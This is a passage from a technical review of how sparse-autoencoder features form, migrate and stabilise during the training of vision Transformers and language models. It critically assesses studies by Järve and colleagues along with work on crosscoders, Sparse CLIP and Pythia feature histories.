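This is still a reasonable definition of similarity, but it is coarser than readers might expect from the phrase "rank correlation". Järve and colleagues propose comparing only the images that activate each feature most. However, Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that two concepts can share their top images and have unrelated activation strengths on all the others. For the same reason, showing that matched features have similar top images is only a modest check on the matching. Järve and colleagues give one such example, a feature from epoch 1 whose best matches at later epochs also responded to tube-like objects.

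### Has the computation moved?

Even a perfect score would show only that information can be read at a layer, not that the layer computes it. Järve and colleagues define migration only as a change in where a feature is most detectable. The network may also have moved the computation, but the same shift could have other causes.

Under this definition, a feature can count as migrating to earlier layers even if it doesn't first appear in an earlier layer. Suppose it is equally detectable at layers 4 to 7 in the first half of training and only at layer 4 in the second half. Its centre moves from 5.5 to 4, and its mean localization is about 0.55, so it counts as migrating earlier. The first layer that contains it is still layer 4, but the later layers no longer preserve it in a readable form.

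A correlated property can have the same effect. If layer 4 starts to represent water, a boat feature from layer 7 may partially match a feature there, because many boats are on water. Or layer 4 may have contained the boat feature all along, but too weakly for its SAE to learn an atom for it. To show that the computation has moved, one would have to intervene, for example by removing the feature at layer 4 and checking whether it also disappears from later layers.

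### Passing one autoencoder along

One way to avoid matching features afterwards is to keep their numbering the same across checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this with SAE-Track, which trains an SAE on a language model's first checkpoint and then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one's weights.

The method relies on activations changing gradually. If the gradient norm is at most $G$, the learning rate is $\eta$, and activations change by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, then one training step moves an activation vector by at most $\eta L G$. An SAE that fits one step should therefore need only small adjustments for the next. But the later SAEs in the main experiment are 5,000 steps apart, which makes the bound 5,000 times as large, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method works, though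 it explains why it might.

The approach requires much less training after the first SAE, which needed 300 million tokens of text. Each later SAE needed 15 million or fewer. Järve and colleagues, who trained their SAEs separately, report using about 192 hours on one GPU for ViT-Tiny, so the reduction in training could matter for larger ViTs.

The main weakness of following features by number is that a unit can keep its number while its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues observed units that shifted from one word to another, or from a word to a broader concept. A shift might mean that one feature in the network turned into another, or that SAE training reused a unit that was no longer needed. Xu and colleagues consider it impractical to follow every initial feature strictly by number, and they describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics.

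An inherited dictionary may also have too few units left for features that form late. Xu and colleagues tested this by starting from the final checkpoint and working backwards, and they found much the same overall course of feature formation. This is good evidence for the general trends, but it doesn't show that each unit followed the same feature in both directions. In one small GPT-2 model, all activation vectors became nearly parallel early in training, which disrupted the tracking until that phase ended.

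Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues apply a similar idea to finetuning in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They start with an SAE trained on the original model and finetune the SAE as well, to see how the model's features change.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder learns features for several sets of activations at once, so it needs no matching step. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for comparing layers and models in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, then applied it to the checkpoints of language models. For an input $x$, the crosscoder takes the activation vector $a^t(x)$ from every checkpoint $t$ and computes

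$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\, a^t(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^t(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{t}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{t},$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. All checkpoints share the code $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder. A feature therefore has one activation per input and a separate atom for each checkpoint, which lets it rotate during training and still keep its number.

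The lengths of these atoms show when a feature is present. In Lindsey and colleagues' version, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors for all checkpoints and a sparsity penalty

$$\sum_t \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{t}\| .$$

If a snout feature doesn't exist at epoch 1, an atom for it at that epoch would add noise to the reconstruction and raise the penalty, so training shrinks the atom towards zero.

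Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 published checkpoints, concentrated early in training, and one middle layer from each of two models. The crosscoder explained about as much variance at each checkpoint as separate SAEs with the same settings, so sharing a code across checkpoints reduces accuracy little, at least in these models.

The shared code limits what a crosscoder can describe, because a feature's relative activations on different inputs can't change from one checkpoint to the next. If a feature first responds to all furry animals and gradually narrows to dogs, the crosscoder has to describe it as a furry-animal feature that fades while a dog feature grows. Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to split one feature in two, since this wastes space in the dictionary, and they rarely saw it happen. But their argument depends on the feature responding to the same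 inputs throughout training, which isn't true of a feature that narrows.

The encoder combines all checkpoints, so a feature's activation can come entirely from the late ones. For example, if a lemon feature forms at epoch 200, pictures of lemons may already share a yellow direction at epoch 1. The crosscoder could use that direction as the lemon feature's early atom, which would make the feature appear to exist before it formed. A separate feature for yellow would reduce this error but not necessarily remove it. However, Ge and colleagues checked atom lengths against linear probes and consider the lengths a usable measure of a feature's strength.

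Features that appear to belong to only one checkpoint deserve particular caution. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that when a crosscoder compares two models, the features exclusive to one of them tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. If this also happens with checkpoints, the features that seem to emerge or disappear between them would tend to have the same problem.

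A crosscoder can span layers as well as checkpoints. In an 18-layer language model, Lindsey and colleagues found that feature directions drift substantially from layer to layer, even where the feature remains strong. This supports Järve and colleagues' decision not to rely on a fixed SAE alone. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that a gradual rise in atom length across layers could mean that several layers compute the feature jointly, or that one layer produces it and the next amplifies it.

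For ViT-Tiny, a single crosscoder for all 12 layers at 32 checkpoints would need 384 decoders. With 960 features, the decoders would have about 71 million weights in total, which is feasible, although covering all of training would probably take more features. This crosscoder would be a useful check on the migration results because it doesn't depend on best-match scores or ties.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, instead train a dictionary on weights, using a language model's readout matrix, which has one row per word and turns the final activation vector into a score for each word. Their dictionary covers every row at 32 checkpoints. A feature is active for a word only if its code for that word, multiplied by the length of its atom at that checkpoint, exceeds a threshold. As the atom shrinks, the feature loses the words with the smallest codes first. The set of words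 can therefore change during training, but the order in which they drop out is fixed, so a feature can't exchange one word for another. The same method would apply to a ViT's classification head, but the head's 1,000 rows would give a dictionary little to learn from, and the method wouldn't show how features change in the layers below.

None of these measures shows whether the network uses a feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, address this by estimating how much the model's preference for the correct answer would fall if a crosscoder feature were set to zero. They make this estimate at each checkpoint and compare the absolute effects. For two checkpoints with effects $E_1$ and $E_2$, the measure is

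$$\frac{|E_2|}{|E_1| + |E_2|} .$$

Effects of 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.3 at the second give a ratio of 0.75, so the feature matters more at the second. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same ratio, so it is informative only for features with a sizeable effect. Bayazit and colleagues analyse the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The result also depends on the task, and a feature that is irrelevant to one task may still matter for another.

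## When and where do features form while a vision Transformer is trained?

Järve and colleagues followed SAE features through the training of two small ViTs. Most features were first detectable in the middle or late layers, and later in layers closer to the input. Features in the deepest layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers, and features for single classes became more common during training. As of October 2026, no other published study appears to have followed SAE features through a ViT's training from scratch, so the direct evidence comes from two runs of one architecture.

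### The two training runs

The researchers trained one ViT-Tiny on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and another on Mixed 10, a smaller collection that groups ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes. The first reached 72.55% accuracy and the second 86.37%. Both trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, and their layers are numbered 0 to 11.

The SAEs for both networks have the same settings (960 features, 32 active on average, CLS token only). Each ImageNet-1k SAE was trained on 100,000 images from the training set. Mixed 10 has only 2,700 test images, so its activation profiles are noisier.

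The researchers picked 138 reference epochs: every epoch up to 100, every tenth from 110 to 280, and every one from 281 to 299. Pairing each epoch with each of the 12 layers gives 1,656 starting points. The researchers followed the features from each starting point backwards and forwards through training. A result for epoch 20 and layer 5 therefore covers the whole history of the features found there, including any movement at epoch 5 or epoch 200.

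One epoch on ImageNet-1k takes about 625 weight updates. If several kinds of feature form within the first few hundred updates, this study can't show which formed first.

### Movement towards the input

Features rarely moved to deeper layers. No more than about 4% did so from any starting point, and the few peaks were mostly at early checkpoints. Features moved towards the input more often, especially those from the first part of training. From the starting points with the strongest movement, features ended an average of about 2.5 layers closer to the input.

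On ImageNet-1k, movement towards the input was most common among features from early layers, even layer 0. Layer 0 features can move this way because the reference layer is only where an SAE found the feature. For example, a feature found at layer 0 might be most detectable around layer 5 early in training and around layer 2 at the end, a move of three layers towards the input.

Järve and colleagues measured the most migration in features found at early checkpoints. They conclude that migration is concentrated early in training, but their drift score doesn't show when a feature moved. It compares the start and end of the period in which the feature is active, and these may be 200 epochs apart.

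Features from reference epoch 1 mostly moved together, from around layers 3 to 5 to around layers 1 to 3. Features from reference epochs 100, 200 and 300 were mostly detectable beyond layer 4 early in training, then shifted by one to three layers towards the end of training. Some movement therefore seems to continue well after the first epochs.

The measurement itself could cause part of the movement. The study includes a feature because an SAE found it at the reference point, so its best matches are likely to be nearby. Further away, the matches become weaker and more scattered, and their average layer tends to move towards the middle of the network. Features from layers 0 and 11, at the two ends of the network, can only move inwards. In the averaged paths, features from epoch 0 did move inwards from both ends, although those from layer 0 rarely moved by more than one layer.

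This effect would make features from deep layers at early checkpoints appear to migrate towards the input. On Mixed 10, migration towards the input was most common among features from later layers, so the effect may partly explain that result. It can't easily explain the ImageNet-1k result, because it would make features from early layers appear to migrate away from the input. The growing number of live features in deep layers can't easily explain the ImageNet-1k result either, because it should shift late matches to deeper layers.

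### Stable features and long-lived features

Stable features became common in the deep layers first. Their share also grew in the early layers, but never to the same extent. Features found in layer 11 at the end of training rarely appeared in other layers at any point during training, while those found in layer 0 did so more often.

A feature's lifetime is the number of epochs between its emergence and its disappearance. Features found in the middle and deep layers early in training tended to have short lifetimes. Some features from early layers lasted for much of training, even though they did not count as stable. This is possible because a feature has to stay near one layer to count as stable, but its lifetime continues as long as it is detectable somewhere in the network.

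Järve and colleagues connect the long lifetimes to a claim by Yun and colleagues that residual connections in BERT, a language model, carry an important early feature to the end of the network, with its weight gradually declining as other features join it. In line with this, features from layer 0 became more spread out across layers as training went on.

A less interesting explanation is that some of these features represent very simple properties, such as the picture's overall brightness. In an untrained ViT, the attention weights are nearly uniform, so the CLS token receives roughly an average of the patches. That average already contains information about brightness. A brightness feature could therefore persist from the first epoch to the last without the network having learned it. Comparing the scores with those from an untrained network would help distinguish the two explanations.

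The training schedule is probably one reason features change so little late in training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose for five epochs and then fell along a cosine curve. If it fell to zero, as is usual, it was at about three quarters of its peak at epoch 100, a quarter at epoch 200 and about 1% at epoch 280. Features can hardly change when the weights are barely changing. The schedule can't explain much of what happened in the first 100 epochs, though, because the learning rate was still high.

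### More features for single classes

Järve and colleagues also sorted features by the classes of the images that activate them. A feature counts as class-specific if its second-strongest class has less than half the activation of its strongest. It counts as a superclass feature if a group of two to ten classes stands out in the same way and the classes share a direct parent in WordNet. The rest are labeled "other".

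| Reference epoch | Class-specific | Superclass | Other | Total | Class-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 | 27.0% |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 | 30.7% |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 | 32.8% |

The last two totals are larger than 960, so they must combine features from more than one SAE. Järve and colleagues don't state which layers they pooled. The 12 layers have 11,520 features between them, so the largest total is only about an eighth of that.

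The combined class-specific share could change simply because the mix of layers changes. Suppose 5% of features in a shallow layer are class-specific, and 40% in a deep one. With 700 live features in the shallow layer and 125 in the deep one, the combined share is about 10%. If the deep layer grows to 700 live features, the combined share rises to 22.5%, although neither layer's own share has changed. The number of live features did increase with depth and training time in this network.

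The rise from 8.5% to 27.0% in the first 100 epochs is harder to explain by a changing mixture of layers, because the total number of features grew by only 16% and the number of "other" features fell. Between epochs 100 and 300, the total grew by 47% and the share rose by only six percentage points, so the changing mixture could account for most or all of that rise. Counts for each layer would show how much it contributed.

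The labels are also cruder than they sound. A feature could count as class-specific with only 10% of its activation on its top class and the rest spread thinly over hundreds of others. But the rule for superclass features is strict. WordNet places killer whales under dolphins and grey whales under baleen whales, so a feature for these two whales would count as "other".

The definition of a dead feature may also exclude the purest class features. Järve and colleagues treat a feature as dead unless it fires on more than 0.1% of the test images, which is 50 images for ImageNet-1k. Each class has 50 validation images, so a feature that fired on every image of one class and on no others would count as dead. If the table uses the same cutoff, it leaves such features out.

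Järve and colleagues found no notable correlation between a feature's migration and whether it was class-specific, superclass or other. But their "other" group could contain colours, textures, object parts and features with no recognisable meaning, so the comparison can't show whether, say, colour features move differently from snout features.

They relate the growing number of class features to an earlier finding that convolutional networks form low-level features first. The table is consistent with this order but doesn't establish it, because a feature that responds to many classes isn't necessarily low-level. A wheel feature, for example, responds to cars, bicycles and aeroplanes.

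### Opposite patterns of label entropy

For a more gradual measure of how selective features are, Järve and colleagues used label entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on class $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

A feature has a label entropy of zero if it responds to only one class. If it responds equally to all classes, its label entropy is 6.9 on ImageNet-1k and 2.3 on Mixed 10. Label entropy was high in the deeper layers on ImageNet-1k but consistently high in the lower layers on Mixed 10.

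Järve and colleagues suggest that the size of the SAE may be responsible. With 960 features, it can't have a separate feature for each of 1,000 classes, but it has more than enough for ten. The number of active features also supports this explanation. If 32 of the 960 features are active per image, the average feature fires on about 1,670 of ImageNet-1k's validation images, as many as 33 classes contain. On Mixed 10, it fires on about 90 test images, and each class has 270. An average feature can therefore fire only on images from one class on Mixed 10, but not on ImageNet-1k.

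This explanation accounts for why deep features on ImageNet-1k can't all be class-specific, but not for the lower entropy in the shallow layers. Every layer has an SAE of the same size, and fewer features are live in the shallow layers, so each should have to cover more images. A larger dictionary would be a simple test. If label entropy in the deep layers stayed high, the network itself might be using shared properties to tell classes apart.

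Measured selectivity also depends on each dataset's labels. A feature that responds to dogs of every breed has zero entropy if "dog" is one of the labels, but high entropy if each breed has its own label. The label entropies would therefore differ even if both networks had learned the same features.

### Why might features become detectable closer to the input?

Several explanations for the movement towards the input fit Järve and colleagues' data, but nobody has tested them on these networks, so they are conjecture.

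One possibility is that early layers take over a feature because it is useful to have it sooner. The residual stream is a sum, so layers 5 and 8 can both add to the same direction. If $c_5$ and $c_8$ are their contributions to a token's vector and $L$ is the loss, the gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_5} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_8} + \text{(the effect of } c_5 \text{ on the loss through layers 6 to 8)} .$$

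Suppose layer 8 begins to add a snout direction that the classification head can use. Layer 5 then receives the same gradient towards that direction. It receives a second gradient towards it if layers 6 to 8 could use the snout feature to build another feature, such as one for dogs. Once layer 5 supplies the snout feature, the remaining error is smaller, so the gradient for layer 8 to add it again is weaker. This would move the computation to an earlier layer, but only if layer 5's inputs are good enough to recognise snouts.

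A second possibility is that only the CLS token changes. The patch tokens might represent snouts at layer 4 throughout training, while the CLS token receives this information only at layer 8 early in training. If attention in earlier layers later learned to pass it to the CLS token, the snout feature would appear to migrate. SAEs trained on patch tokens could test this.

The training recipe suggests a third explanation. Järve and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a factor of 0.75. By the usual convention, this means that each layer learns at 0.75 times the rate of the layer after it, so the ratio between layer 0 and layer 11 is

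$$0.75^{11} \approx 0.042 .$$

The learning rate for layer 0, the first layer, was thus about one twenty-fourth of layer 11's. The optimizer, AdamW, largely evens out differences in gradient size, so the first layer's weights should have moved less at each step by roughly the same ratio.

Different learning rates across layers could produce three of the main findings. Deep layers would change quickly at first, which fits their short-lived early features. They would also settle sooner, while shallow layers kept changing. And a feature might appear in a deep layer first because the shallow layers needed more time to learn it. Järve and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Training the same network with equal learning rates in all layers would show how much of the pattern remains.

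Finally, late layers may simply have stopped preserving some features in a readable form, which would also shift their average layer towards the input.

### One small architecture, trained once per dataset

Repeating the study with a new SAE seed would probably change the history of many individual features, but it should affect averages over hundreds of features less. Repeating it with a new ViT seed would test whether the pattern across layers recurs when the network starts from different random weights.

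Järve and colleagues trained each SAE for 150 passes through its data, or around 3,700 updates for ImageNet-1k, because training to convergence would have taken too much compute. In their preliminary tests, the loss had started to level off by this point. They did nothing to revive dead features. Reconstruction loss was highest in deep layers and late in the Transformer's training, where they suspect the representations are more complex.

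A low loss is easy to reach in early layers because the CLS tokens of different images are still similar there. The higher loss in deep layers does not necessarily mean that the deep SAEs are worse, so explained variance would be a better comparison. If the deep SAEs are worse, they should match features less reliably, which would tend to make deep features look less stable. Worse SAEs are therefore an unlikely explanation for the high stability of deep features.

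Late features are also hard to trace back to the start of training. He et al. found that an SAE trained on the final checkpoint of a language model's readout matrix failed to reconstruct early checkpoints. If ViT-Tiny is similar, the early positions of late features will depend mostly on best matches in newly trained SAEs, and some of those positions could belong to broader precursors.

Järve and colleagues argue that the results should extend to larger ViTs, citing research in which ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base had similar representations according to CKA. This is weak support, since they study features because CKA can't be used to identify which ones two networks share. ViT-Base also has four times as many dimensions as ViT-Tiny, so it may have less need to store features with overlapping directions.

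The comparison between the datasets doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Mixed 10 has fewer classes and a smaller test set, and its run used a smaller batch size, which also lowered the peak learning rate to a quarter of the other run's. Over 300 epochs, its network was updated about 45,000 times, compared with about 188,000 for ImageNet-1k. The broad migration patterns were still similar, which is some evidence that they don't depend on these details. But both runs used the same layer-wise decay, so the similarity doesn't rule that out as a cause.

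Järve and colleagues cite Sharon and Dar, who studied whole representations and found that deeper layers can change more than others when training continues long after a network fits its data. ViT-Tiny's deep layers were stable, but its training did not include such a phase, so the two results don't contradict each other. Those layers may not stay stable in longer training.

### Sparse features during CLIP training

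Järve and colleagues studied only supervised networks. For CLIP, the closest evidence comes from a network with sparse features built in. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) expanded the final output of a large ViT from 768 to 55,296 numbers and set negative values to zero. Training this network from scratch produced sparse features without an SAE. In one version, fewer than 0.5% of the features were active on average. Without any training on ImageNet's labels, this version reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP.

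Image and text outputs share the same list of features, so a feature can respond to both images and text. Qin and colleagues inspected the features after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100% of training. After 1%, most features already responded to both, in roughly the same proportions as at the end. However, they were active about ten times as often as at the end, so the code became much sparser later in training.

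Even 1% of this training run covers about 130 million image-text pairs, because the network trained on 2.2 billion pairs for about six epochs. That is about a third as many images as ViT-Tiny processed in its 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k. Features that respond only to images or only to words might therefore have formed first and merged before the network was first inspected.

Some features changed their meaning completely. One responded to beards, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. When it switched to Beckham, another feature began responding to Gosling. The Gosling detector had moved to a different unit, which a method that tracks features by number would have missed.

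Other features became narrower or broader. One began with general sports pictures, narrowed to football and ended up detecting Lionel Messi. Another started with British-style houses and later represented British culture more widely. A feature for the dog rose, a wild plant, first responded to red fruits and a random assortment of animals, then to rose hips, and finally to the plant and its hips. These examples show that features can be replaced or refined over a long period, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for illustration.

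Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to an ordinary CLIP. Their network's output was limited to nonnegative features, while an ordinary CLIP's output can point in any direction. They also looked only at the final output, so their results don't show whether features move between layers.

### Concept geometry in CLIP's layers

Some evidence comes from inside an ordinary CLIP, but it concerns labelled concepts rather than SAE features. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP network from scratch and followed 1,000 visual concepts at five layers and six checkpoints. For each concept, they scaled the vectors of images containing it to length one and averaged them. The direction of this average is the concept's axis. The concept's span is the largest cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the axis and any of these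 vectors.

Compared with epoch 10, the axes had rotated substantially at every layer examined. The spans became wider in layers 2 to 8 but narrower in the last layer, where they fell from about 0.61 to 0.28. This means that the angle between the axis and the furthest image fell from about 67 degrees to about 44. If SAE features rotate in a similar way, a fixed SAE would lose many of them between checkpoints.

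The narrowing in the last layer doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP learned to separate these concepts there. Tang and colleagues tested the regions defined by axis, span and vector length in a finished CLIP of similar design. When they drew equal numbers of images with and without a concept, only about 55% of the images inside its region contained it, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, so the regions overlap almost completely. All the images may have moved closer together in the last layer, which would shrink every region without making any concept more distinct. The rotation could also be a shift in the average of all images, especially as the changes were fairly uniform across concepts. Subtracting that average before computing the axes would help to test this.

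*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) also studies the representations of a supervised ViT-Small over training. It compares the geometry of whole representations, so, like CKA, it can't show which features form or move.

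## Do other models and training objectives show the same course?

Other models show only part of this pattern. Features in language models also change fastest at the very start of training, and both language models and convolutional networks tend to form simple features before complex ones. There is much less evidence outside ViT-Tiny that features move towards the input. In self-supervised ViTs, patch tokens also change late in training, in ways that the CLS token of a small classifier can't reveal.

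### Simple and complex features in a ResNet

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained a convolutional network, ResNet50, on ImageNet for 90 epochs. It reached 78.9% accuracy. From the second-to-last layer of the finished network they extracted 10,000 features, about five times the number of neurons, using an older dictionary method instead of an SAE. They measured the complexity of each feature $z$ by how soon a linear probe can predict it on the way through the $n$ layers:

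$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big).$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, and $I$ measures how much better the probe predicts the feature with that vector than without it. Features for sky, sea, straight lines and watermarks had low complexity, meaning a probe could find them in most layers. Features for whiskers, insect legs and ears were among the most complex.

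The researchers measured when a feature forms using the same formula, with epochs in place of layers, and always probed the second-to-last layer. The two scores had a correlation of nearly 0.5, so complex features tended to become readable later in training, but about three quarters of the variation in timing remains unexplained. Some of the correlation may not require learning, since a probe could probably find a colour feature in an untrained network too.

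The researchers also measured each feature's importance, meaning its average contribution to a class score. The important features were not especially simple after one epoch, but they were by epoch 90. When the researchers extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch, average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, while the complexity of the most important 1% fell. They call this sedimentation and conclude that the network gradually makes its important features available in earlier layers.

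This resembles the movement towards the input in ViT-Tiny, but Fel and colleagues did not match features between epochs. If a network relies most on a whisker feature with complexity 0.8 at epoch 20 and on a fur-colour feature with complexity 0.4 at epoch 90, the complexity of its most important feature has halved, although neither feature has moved. Järve and colleagues matched features but didn't measure their importance, so neither study shows that important features move towards the input. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that their score can overestimate complexity early in training, when features are not yet in a form that a linear probe can use.

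Their ResNet results do support one explanation for the long-lived early features in ViT-Tiny. For the 100 simplest features, the residual connections carried nearly all the information from the third block onwards. The 100 most complex features built up gradually as successive blocks added to them.

### Broad features before class features

Besides the two ViT-Tiny runs, direct evidence from ViTs also comes from *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks* (2026), a preprint that tracks features through 55 training runs. According to Nature Portfolio's *Machine Learning Checklist* for the preprint, dated March 2026, the networks were ResNet-18, ViT-Small and CCT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. They trained on the small-image datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The checklist also mentions controls for the size and initialization of the SAEs.

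The preprint reports that in all three architectures, features useful across the whole task came first, then features for superclasses, then features for single classes. The ViT-Tiny results match the start and end of this sequence, since class-specific features became more common during training. They don't match the middle, because Järve and colleagues found some class-specific features after one epoch but no superclass ones. Their strict rule for superclasses may explain the difference. CIFAR-100 also comes with 20 ready-made groups of classes, which makes superclass features easier to recognise.

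The preprint also reports experiments that altered how the coarse structure formed. Corrupting the boundaries between superclasses made the networks worse at forming class distinctions later. A curriculum that built the coarse structure first reduced the resources needed for this later step 6.7-fold, with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are better evidence than timing alone that class features depend on coarser ones, though corrupted superclasses may also harm class features directly by making the training signal noisier.

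### From words to grammar in language models

Language models learn from text, so their features can't be compared one by one with those of a ViT, but the overall course can. Xu and colleagues studied one early layer of the language model Pythia-410M. For each feature $i$ of the final SAE, they took the 25 inputs that activate it most and looked at how similar the model's activation vectors for these inputs had been at earlier checkpoints $t$:

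$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{inputs of feature } i) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random inputs}).$$

Each term is an average over all pairs of inputs. A value near zero means the feature's inputs are no more alike than random ones.

Features for a single token, such as "century", had a high score even before training. The inputs for a concept feature, such as user authentication, started out scattered. They gradually came together at checkpoints 5, 10 and 15 (steps 16, 512 and 5,000 of 143,000 in Pythia's schedule) and formed tight clusters by checkpoint 60 (step 50,000). Xu and colleagues therefore describe a warmup phase, an emergent phase and a convergent phase.

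Training does little to produce the token features in the warmup phase, since even a random network produces similar vectors for the same word in similar contexts. An analysis that starts from the final features also misses any that formed early and later disappeared.

Bayazit and colleagues could see such losses because they trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. They used the middle layer of three language models with about a billion parameters each, and gave each crosscoder 16,384 features. Their main test was whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%. The later checkpoint is only 1.4% of the way through the model's full training on 286 billion tokens.

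At 1 billion training tokens, the features that mattered most for agreement included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". At 4 billion, they included a feature for plural nouns that describe people. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its measured effect at the last of three checkpoints, long after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo-1B also kept forming more abstract features late in its 3-trillion-token training run. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, shared features replaced some single-language ones, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

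Stable performance is therefore weak evidence that features have stopped changing. However, the researchers interpreted only the ten most influential features per checkpoint and task, and compared the effects of at most about 100 features across checkpoints, so they can't say how much of the whole dictionary was still changing.

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit report clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular subjects emerge. Xu and colleagues' score rises more gradually. The two results are compatible because a feature that strengthens steadily still crosses any fixed cutoff at a particular moment.

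The language results also show that "simple before specific" combines two claims, that simple features form before complex ones and that broad features form before narrow ones. The second is not a general rule, because a detector for "-ans" is narrower than a detector for plural nouns yet forms first. In ViT-Tiny, the narrowest features became common late. The first claim may be general, since early features need little computation in both cases. A language model receives the identity of each token as its input, so detecting one token is easy, whereas recognising one breed of dog from pixels is hard.

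### Do persistent features carry the computation?

A feature that forms early may last because the network depends on it, or only because nothing replaces it. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tested this in two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, in their preprint *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each of four layers at seven checkpoints. They matched features one to one by the correlation of their activation profiles, and treated unmatched features as newly born or dead.

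They report that the rate of births per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps (0.7% of training). Part of this drop comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. The next interval is 9,000 steps long, and a feature can be born only once within it, so the rate would fall even if every interval had the same number of births. The total number of births also fell, which is more convincing evidence of an early change. If each token on which a new feature fires counts as one birth, Pythia-160M had 1,288,000 births in the first 1,000 steps and 154,000 in the next 9,000, while Pythia-410M had 1,414,000 and 287,000. These models therefore do reorganize early, but less than the 40-fold drop suggests.

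Stecher and colleagues call a feature persistent if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialization. The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49. By step 1,000, 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one were present. The definition favours early features, since none that forms after step 40,000 can qualify. When the researchers required stability in all six checkpoints, the share present by step 1,000 necessarily rose to 100%, because step 1,000 is one of the six.

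They then removed whole groups of features at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The comparison groups were broad features that had not persisted and "leaves", features with no narrower ones below them in a hierarchy based on which tokens activate each feature. The table gives the increase in prediction loss, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
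|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent features clearly does the most damage in the larger model, but in the smaller one the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap widely. In the larger model, removing the leaves does more damage than removing the broad, non-persistent features, which also counts against the claim that the hierarchy shows which features matter.

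Splitting the smaller model's 51 features by how easy they are to interpret weakens the result further. Removing the 19 hardest to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text encoding, raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which respond to features of language such as word endings and discourse markers, raised it by only 0.001. Stecher and colleagues maintain that their result survives without the first group, but that group seems to account for nearly all of the measured damage. Its equivalent in a ViT might be features for position rather than for snouts or wheels.

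Broad features also seemed far more likely to survive. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest features at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. The true gap may be smaller, because a feature counts as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of sampled tokens, and a narrow feature close to this limit can "die" after a small drop in activity.

In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's predictions continued to improve. The layer's activations had collapsed into far fewer effective dimensions, and the SAE could no longer represent them well. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the final number of active features, which was 38 instead of 37. A mass disappearance of SAE features in a ViT could likewise come from a change in the shape of its activations,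 without any loss of ability.

The most useful finding for research on ViTs is that by step 1,000, the persistent features already fired on much the same tokens as at the end of training, although their directions were still close to random relative to their final ones. Xu and colleagues also found that directions keep drifting after a feature has acquired a stable meaning. These findings support the decision to match ViT features by activation profile, and they fit the rotation of concept axes in CLIP.

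### Patch tokens in self-supervised ViTs

Järve and colleagues name self-supervised training and patch tokens as open questions, and suggest a small masked autoencoder as a practical next test. Two findings made without SAEs suggest that patch tokens might follow a different course.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens emerged about a third of the way through training, in the middle layers and mostly on uniform background. Smaller models didn't have them. Linear probes recovered less about the patch itself from these tokens than from ordinary ones, but more about the class of the whole image. The network seems to use uninformative patches to store global information. When it is trained with registers, which are extra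 tokens added to the input, it uses those instead.

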